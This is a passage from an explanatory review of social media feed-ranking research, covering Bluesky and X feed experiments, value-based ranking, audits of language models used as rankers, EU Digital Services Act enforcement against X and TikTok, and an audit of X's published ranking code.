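Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the post-election increase in political posts at 57.3%, so the 80% figure may apply only to outrage. People with the engagement feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share differently.

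The diversified feed showed people less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed did. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement feed's users did. This is better evidence against a trade-off with user satisfaction than the Challenge provides, but the researchers built the engagement feed themselves, and a commercial one may be more enjoyable. The chronological feed also gave people a positive experience with less contentious content. Neither account reports whether people enjoyed Bluesky more with the diversified feed than with the chronological one, which a platform would need to know before building the more complicated feed.

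Northwestern University and Kellogg Insight disagree about how the diversified feed works. Northwestern writes that it made toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely, while Kellogg Insight writes that it only reduced the visibility of certain accounts and did not moderate content. If the ranking demoted toxic posts directly, the fall in toxicity mainly confirms that the software worked. The result is more interesting if it didn't, because that would mean a platform can reduce toxicity without judging what anyone says.

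The two accounts also differ on how the engagement feed distorted users' sense of what others find acceptable. Brady told Northwestern University that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it was. The second version fits better with Brady's explanation that toxic posts often come with visible pushback.

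According to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in the Bluesky study engaged with toxic posts, or with the emotional, moralising posts about their own group that the engagement feed promoted. A small number of active users produced most of the signals that spread this content to everyone else. The low participation in hostile exchanges may well apply elsewhere, although Bluesky's users lean left and the study covered eight weeks around an election, which are not typical.

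### Ranking by a user's own values

The rankings so far embody the researchers' idea of a good feed. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users decide. Their system uses the same list of 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues' audit of X, including caring, achievement, tradition and tolerance. The language model GPT-4o scores how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 (not at all) to 6. Users give each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The ranking score has the same form as an engagement score, with values in place of predicted actions:

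score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Here v₁ is the post's score for the first value and w₁ is the user's weight for it. Suppose Priya sets her weight for caring to 1 and for achievement to −0.5, and leaves the rest at zero.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospice asks for volunteers | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A nurse wins an award for looking after patients | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| A weather forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
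| An insult to a stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A man announces his third promotion | 0 | 5 | −2.5 |

If Priya changes achievement to 0.5, the nurse's post rises to 7 and overtakes the hospice, and the promotion overtakes the forecast.

One weakness is that a post that contradicts a value scores 0, the same as an unrelated post. In the example, asking for more caring therefore does not push the insult below the weather forecast. When posts tie, the system keeps X's original order, and X may well have put the insult first. Giving negative scores to posts that contradict a value would fix this.

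GPT-4o's scores were slightly closer to the average human rating than an individual rater's were, with a typical error of 0.95 points compared with 1.07. The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the resulting feeds. In the first experiment, 141 X users filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw pairs of feeds made from their own posts. One feed was in X's order and the other was ranked by a value they held strongly. Participants chose the feed they thought contained more of that value and were right 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 100% for preserving nature to 47% for avoiding upsetting others.

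In the second experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, as summarised on its website, 250 people set the weights with sliders and then picked the right feed 63.4% of the time. Success fell from 72.6% with one active value to 61.5% with several, which is a problem because few people care about only one value.

The website also reports that the new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). The website concludes that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want. The correlation is weak support for that, because sorting posts alphabetically would probably also give a figure near zero. Epstein and colleagues' finding that For You amplifies posts that clash with users' values is more direct evidence.

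Neither experiment tested whether people would enjoy such a feed for a month or feel differently about their opponents.

### Echo chambers and the choice of values

People who rank their feeds by their own values may stop hearing from anyone who disagrees with them. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences showed users less from the other party, and a values feed probably would too, since some values are more common in one party. Users could give tolerance more weight, but those who most need to hear from opponents may be the least likely to do so.

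The harm depends on which posts disappear from the feed, since losing an opponent's argument about taxes is worse than losing an opponent's insult. A platform could reduce the harm by ranking posts by values within each side's share of the feed, or by combining the value ranking with a bridging score. None of these trials tested either method.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that platforms or governments could use the system to impose values on users. Sliders make this harder, but somebody still has to choose the list of values and the default settings. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an earlier tool that let users re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues prefer their own list of 19 because the theory behind it describes which values conflict. But their formula adds up the values, so a conflict affects the ranking only if the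 user's weights reflect it. Defaults may matter more than the length of the list, since most people in Gauthier and colleagues' sample had kept X's default feed.

### Asking users, and what it costs

Platforms already use some signals other than engagement. YouTube promotes sources it considers authoritative and has long included viewer surveys in its ranking, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, and Facebook began adding survey answers in 2019.

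A platform can train a model on a sample of answers and add the predicted answer to the ranking score. In the first section's example, a photo of a garden scored 0.154 and a jibe about a politician 0.56. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the garden photo worth seeing and a 10% chance for the jibe. If such an answer counts as much as one like, the scores become 0.754 and 0.66, and the garden photo ranks higher. The platform can add ratings of a news source's quality in the same way.

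In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) point out that questions about single posts tire users and that the answers are hard to generalise. They looked for broader preferences by interviewing 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources.

Each participant then designed a news feed for an imaginary person. These feeds had more reliable sources than a reference feed built to maximise engagement, and participants considered them more satisfying. Participants gave weight to accuracy and diversity, but also kept posts that their imaginary reader would find entertaining or relevant.

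The study is useful for learning which trade-offs people make, but it can't show how common the gap is because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one. People may also be more high-minded when designing for somebody else than when choosing for themselves.

There is little evidence on whether re-ranking feeds drives users away, which is a central commercial question. Engagement-based feeds retain users better than chronological ones, but other alternatives would not necessarily lose users. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, people with cleaner feeds were no more likely to drop out, but the researchers had told everyone to use X daily, so the trial is a poor test of retention.

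The Challenge provides better evidence because it lasted for months. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so the changes of 12 to 22 seconds a day may be close to the long-run effect. Even 22 seconds a day could still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a 2026 experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues, who suggest that regulation may be necessary because platforms may hesitate to adopt rankings that threaten their business.

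### Language models as rankers

Most of these systems rely on language models to judge posts, and platforms have started to give the models a larger role. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2025, X was using its model Grok to rank both the For You and Following feeds. Bluesky has a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to build a feed from a user's description.

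Pagan, Barrie and colleagues tested what such models choose. In each trial they gave a model 100 random posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the best ten. They used three models (GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and six instructions, which asked for posts that were, for example, informative, engaging or controversial. The models considered 540,000 posts in total and selected 54,000. (The paper gives the larger figure as the number of selections.)

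All three models favoured polarising posts. This preference was second strongest when they were simply told to rank the posts, which suggests that a vague instruction does not produce a neutral feed. The models tended to avoid toxic posts when asked for informative ones, but not when asked for engaging ones.

The finding on polarisation may partly reflect how much of each platform's content is news. The average polarisation score was 0.45 on X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit. The share of posts about news and social concerns closely matched these scores, at 45%, 78% and 82%. The same type of classifier produced both measures, so a post may get a high polarisation score mainly because it is about the news.

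On X, the models also over-represented left-leaning authors, although 43% of the posts came from right-leaning authors and 18% from left-leaning ones. The models received only the text of the posts. But the researchers had used other language models to infer the authors' politics, and could not classify 37% of the authors.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), a second audit, published in November, avoided that problem by using 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users who had reported their own characteristics in a survey. The table shows the results when the models saw only the text of the posts. It gives how much larger or smaller each group's share was among the posts the models chose than among those they passed over.

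| Authors | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | +3.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | −2.7 |
| Left-leaning | +3.8 |
| Right-leaning | +2.6 |
| Centrist | −4.9 |
| Black | −1.6 to −2.7, depending on the model |

The political result differs from that of the April audit. Both left-leaning and right-leaning authors gained, and centrists lost. The November figures are more trustworthy because nobody had to guess the authors' politics, but the two audits also used different posts.

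A tendency to select news is again part of the explanation. News and social concerns were the subject of 15% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 49% of posts by those aged 65 or over, so a model that favours news will also favour older people, even without data on age. When the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and other measured features, the typical link between an author's group and selection shrank by about a third. The rest may come from aspects of language that they did not measure.

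Revealing authors' identities to the models made little difference, so hiding them would not solve the problem. Showing the models likes and follower counts generally made the inequalities worse. The advantage for older authors also varied with the wording of the instruction, from −1.7 points when the models had to pick popular posts to 11.5 points when they had to pick controversial ones.

These results suggest caution in asking a model to build a good feed, but they apply less directly to the systems in the trials. Piccardi et al. and Jahanbakhsh et al. used a model to score posts against written definitions, then ordered the posts by a fixed rule. The model's biases therefore have less influence on the ranking, and other people can check the scores against human judgements. Diverse Approval is more vulnerable to these biases because it relies on a model to predict what an average Republican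 and an average Democrat would enjoy.

Scoring can still be unfair. If a model misclassifies one group's slang as hostility, the rule will consistently demote that group's posts, and an average error of 0.95 points across all authors would not reveal it. Researchers could test for this directly with the posts from the November audit. They could have people rate a sample for hostility or for the 19 values, run the classifiers on the same posts, and compare the errors by the authors' age, race and politics.

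## Outside access under EU law and X's published code

Most of the studies so far inferred what a recommender does from its results. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, gives outsiders legal rights to see more. Its strictest rules cover services with over 45 million monthly users in the EU. X has voluntarily published much of its ranking code, which gives some idea of how much such access would reveal.

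### What the law requires

The DSA does not prescribe how platforms must rank posts. Six of its articles impose duties that affect recommenders:

| Article | What a very large platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain its main ranking parameters in plain language |
| 34 | Assess the systemic risks it creates, including through the design of its recommender |
| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
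| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |
| 40 | Give vetted researchers the non-public data they need to study systemic risks |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. Profiling means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as which videos they would like.

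### How the duties have worked

The explanations that platforms publish under Article 27 leave out most of what a reader would need to understand a feed. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed them for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which had brought together 16 experts on recommenders. The platforms list the signals they use, but only TikTok and Snap indicated which count most, and both named engagement. No platform disclosed how much weight each prediction gets or how it judges whether its recommender is working. A user can learn that a feed takes comments into account, but not whether a comment counts as much as two likes or 30.

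TikTok's 2025 risk report shows how a platform can assess a risk without measuring it. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes how the report treats "Concentrated Content", meaning repeated videos on a theme that may harm well-being even though each video follows the rules. TikTok groups this with overuse, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and rates the whole category "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them.

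The main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models that are supposed to prevent runs of similar videos. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition they allow. Part of its evidence for the lower rating is the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But as Isola points out, removals cannot show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that break no rules. Most of the videos Chase Nasca saw in his last two weeks broke no rules. A more useful figure would be the proportion of users who get, say, 20 videos about sadness in a day, with and without dispersion.

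The yearly audits under Article 37 could in principle catch such gaps. Bekavac and Mayer cite other researchers' warning that, without concrete methods, audits of systemic risk may become "audit-washing". An auditor could confirm that TikTok assessed the risk, rated it and installed dispersion models without finding out what the feed shows people. Guidehouse's review of Meta's housing adverts had a similar weakness, because Meta supplied the totals that Guidehouse checked.

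Platforms have mostly met Article 38 with chronological feeds or feeds that are the same for everyone. Moehring and colleagues report that these are often hard to find and understand, so few people use them. They also worry that people who try such a feed and dislike it will switch back, letting platforms claim that users prefer engagement-based ranking. Article 38 does little to encourage better alternatives. A feed ranked by predicted survey answers would probably count as profiling, so it gives users no right to one.

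Enforcement of Article 40 has so far concerned public data, which should be the easier kind to obtain. The European Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers' access to it. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over public data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Access to non-public data could reveal much more. Bekavac and Mayer argue that nothing in Article 40 excludes source code, but the DSA doesn't mention source code, so a platform could dispute a request for it.

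### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. It was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA, according to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Commission found three breaches:

- X's blue checkmark misleads users, because it looks like proof of identity but anyone can get one by paying for a subscription.
- X's database of adverts is not transparent or reliable enough for researchers to look for threats.
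- X obstructed researchers' access to public data.

None of these breaches concerned how X ranks posts. X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

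The fine came out of a wider investigation that the Commission opened in December 2023. The part of that investigation covering X's recommender continued after the fine, and the Commission extended it on 26 January 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the extension covers X's switch to a recommender based on its language model, Grok.

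On the same day, the Commission opened another case over Grok's role in spreading sexualised images of real people, including children. One question is whether X assessed the risks before it added Grok's features. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), published on 3 December, still describes that case as a test of whether the EU can enforce the law.

### The case against TikTok

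The European Commission's investigation of TikTok began on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online, and has produced three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The first, in February, concerned addictive design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission argues that these features put users into "autopilot mode" and that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

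Those signs are meant to measure what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, which total viewing time can't show. Frequent use at 2 a.m. on a school night is at least a hint of it, although some people who stay up late are enjoying themselves.

The Commission wants TikTok to gradually disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. It considers the existing time limits too easy to dismiss and says parental controls require time and skill from parents. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

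The July findings concerned minors' accounts. TikTok lets minors make their accounts public and can recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

The findings of 6 November are the most relevant to ranking. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission says that repeated recommendations of videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm users' mental health. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called this EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The investigation of X's ranking, then nearly three years old, had evidently not yet led to such a challenge.

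Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. An official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

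The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok can examine the evidence, but outside researchers can't check how the tests were done. This matters because results can depend on how a test account behaves, as they probably did in Pecher and colleagues' audit, where the accounts liked every cookery video.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. Its proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. Depending on the final wording, a platform might be able to comply by adding survey answers to its ranking score and giving them very little weight.

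All three sets of findings are preliminary. TikTok can reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker reports that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

### Tracing a reply through X's code

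The Commission did not need to read TikTok's code to allege that the feed causes harm, but source code should be more useful for finding the cause of the harm. When Twitter first released its code in March 2023, Musk said that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer's audit, published in November 2026, tested this claim on the version released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines.

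The researchers worked backwards. They listed the components that X had publicly described as new or in use, then started from the code that assembles the timeline and looked for each one. They set aside any component that the current timeline never calls. For the rest, they traced each piece of information back to its source, until they either found the source in the published code or reached a dead end. They then put each component in one of four classes:

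| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II | The rule, but not the numbers X uses | The penalty for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| III | Only that the software calls another system | Grok's labels for posts |
| IV | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts |

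To show what this means in practice, Bekavac and Mayer followed a reply by a paying subscriber on its way to someone who doesn't follow that subscriber:

1. One of about 35 sources finds the reply. Hidden settings determine which sources run (class II), and several of them search databases outside the release (class III).
2. Filters check that the reply is less than 48 hours old and that the user hasn't already seen it (class I).
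3. The software adds information such as the author's subscriber status, a score for how well the post matches the user's interests and, if the feature is on, Grok's labels. All of this comes from other systems (class III).
4. A model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement (class III). The software combines the predictions using hidden weights, then lowers the score because the post is a reply from a stranger (class II).
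5. If they are switched on, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Outsiders can read the filters but can't see how Grok chooses the labels.
6. The software inserts adverts and other modules at fixed positions (class I). One of these modules, a video carousel, depends on a product that is missing from the release (class IV).

Outsiders can therefore check the age limit and the advert positions, but not what determines whether the reply appears above a friend's holiday photo.

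### The 13 missing parts

The audit found 13 places where code that the timeline uses depends on something missing from the published code. Five of the missing items concern scoring: two ranking models, the systems that produce the interest and reputation scores, and the values of the 30 ranking weights. The published code sets every weight to zero, so running it unchanged would give every post the same score.

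Three more concern Grok: the prompts and model that produce its labels, the definitions of those labels, and the codes that identify its topics. Another four are the table of evergreen posts, an index of evergreen videos, the source of the gold, grey and older verification badges, and the product behind the video carousel. The last is the group of switches that determine which components run.

The missing definitions matter because Grok's labels include "spam", "low quality" and "slop". If Grok tended to label one group's slang as low quality, outsiders couldn't tell from the release. Grok also labels posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations, and the audit found nothing in the release to contradict that. But the software can record how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts each user receives. This logging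 is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X turns it on or how it uses the records. The DSA bans targeting ads with profiles based on sensitive data such as political opinions.

The 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from subscribers with a blue checkmark, but the audit found that by 2025 those multipliers were gone or no longer ran. Subscriber status had become one of the ranking model's inputs, so it could raise a post's score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

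Old code can mislead auditors too. The release contains 36 references to settings that only abandoned 2023 code uses, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who didn't check for abandoned code might have reported that X was suppressing its competitors.

### Reasons for secrecy and what to ask for

Platforms have two main reasons to withhold such details. Ranking weights and experiments are trade secrets, and publishing the exact rules for detecting spam would help spammers avoid them. Bekavac and Mayer accept that any platform will keep some things private for these reasons, but point out that outsiders can't tell whether a particular omission is justified. The spam argument is much stronger for withholding a detection threshold than for withholding the relative value of a like and a reply.

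Their answer is to replace general demands for transparency with requests for specific items:

- the weights and switches that X actually uses, including those in experiments
- Grok's prompts, the definitions of its labels and its accuracy on each label
- a list of which code is in use
- new releases whenever the live system changes
- the scores of similar posts with subscriber status switched on and off
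- a sample of the labels that Grok has already given to posts

Auditors need the stored labels because Grok may give a different answer if someone runs it again on the same post. Publishing its prompts would therefore not be enough to reproduce a past decision.

Most of these items would go to vetted researchers rather than the public, which should reduce the risk from spammers. The settings would also help to check whether X changed its reply prediction as Nikita Bier described in his claim about ragebait.

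Bekavac and Mayer argue that evidence from code could also affect legal liability. US and EU law protect platforms from some claims over what users post, but a platform chooses its own ranking weights. The argument is simpler in the EU, where the DSA makes platforms responsible for risks from their recommenders. Moehring and colleagues note that US courts have disagreed about whether the protection covers recommendations, and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

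### The January 2026 release

The audit did not cover the rewritten code that X published separately in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer explain that they had already begun their analysis, and that X's help pages refer to the older code.

The new system ranks posts with a Grok-based model that learns from each user's history of likes, replies and other actions. According to PPC Land (2026), X said it had removed every hand-designed feature and most hand-written rules. If so, some of the audit's findings, such as the use of subscriber status, may no longer apply. The model still predicts 15 actions, four of which count against a post: choosing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

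The release left out the weights, the trained model, the data, and the code for choosing adverts, which Musk had promised to include. X described the published model as representative of the one it uses, apart from some changes for scale. The larger release of August 2026 included weights, so outsiders can now see how much weight a predicted reply carries. They still need the trained model to know which posts it predicts will get replies.

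Code with fewer hand-written rules is shorter and easier to read, but less informative. An auditor can find a rule that doubles subscribers' scores by reading the code. If a model has instead learned from users' behaviour to favour certain accounts, the code won't show it, and the auditor will have to test the model itself.

### Measuring long-term value

Moehring and colleagues think that the usual choice between engagement-based and chronological feeds is a false one. They want platforms to serve users' long-term value, meaning what people want when they think about it and look ahead. Their main proposals, written with US law in mind, would require platforms to:

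- publish their data sources and ranking weights, how they measure long-term value, and how they judge the teams that build recommenders
- offer at least one feed designed for long-term value, and make such a feed the default for minors
- run "holdout" experiments that last at least 12 months, have an independent party audit them and publish the combined results

Outside the US, the group would also make long-term value the default for adults and require platforms to measure harm to vulnerable groups.

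The rule about teams addresses incentives inside companies. If engineers' pay and promotion depend on engagement, they have little reason to launch a feed that people use less but value more. Facebook, for example, was reluctant to weaken downstream MSI at the expense of its main metric.

In a holdout experiment, a group of users keeps the old design while everyone else gets the new one. Suppose a video app makes its feed harder to leave, and viewing rises by 3% in a two-week test. A year later, people with the new feed may be quitting the app faster than people in the holdout group, which the short test could not have shown. Platforms can run such comparisons for a long time, as Twitter did by keeping a control group on a chronological feed for years.

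### Objections to the proposals

"Long-term value" is a loose standard because Moehring and colleagues let platforms choose how to measure it. One measure they mention is daily use tracked over time, on which an addictive app could score very well. As a safeguard, they propose that public authorities run their own surveys across platforms, as regulators in the UK and Australia already do.

Surveys also need careful questions, because people can regret an app's invention for what it does to others even if they are glad to use it themselves. Moehring and colleagues cite a 2024 poll in which almost half of Generation Z users reportedly regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, compared with far fewer for YouTube and Netflix.

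The group is also too confident about some engagement signals. It treats a long comment on someone else's post as a clearer sign of what a user wants than a like or a click. Facebook's 2018 formula gave heavy weight to longer comments and rewarded quarrels.

To protect trade secrets, the group would have platforms list their ranking weights from largest to smallest and report only which quarter of the list each one falls into. This could hide differences that change the order of posts. In the first section's example, the garden photo and the political jibe swap places when a reply is worth about 4.4 likes, but a reply worth three likes and one worth 27 could both be in the top quarter.

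US free-speech law limits what governments can require of platforms. A federal appeals court found that a California law requiring platforms to disclose their moderation policies on subjects such as hate speech probably violated the First Amendment. Moehring and colleagues therefore kept their US disclosure proposals narrow, but they don't guarantee that the proposals would survive in court.

There are some signs that narrower rules can succeed. In late 2024 a federal judge let California's limits on algorithmic feeds for minors take effect, distinguishing ranking that expresses a point of view from ranking that only maximises time spent. The same year, Minnesota passed a law requiring platforms to disclose how they weigh quality and users' stated preferences against engagement, as well as any experiments on more than 1,000 users, including negative effects.

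If a holdout group doesn't receive 50 changes made over a year, comparing it with other users shows the combined effect of those changes but not which one was responsible. The comparison also doesn't measure effects on publishers, and neither did the trials that changed individual users' feeds.

The most serious objection is that a holdout can deny people a change that would protect them, as TikTok's test of its safer feed may have done. A law requiring 12-month holdouts would need an exception for safety fixes, or a rule that the test must stop as soon as the fix is shown to work. The law could also limit the size of the holdout group.
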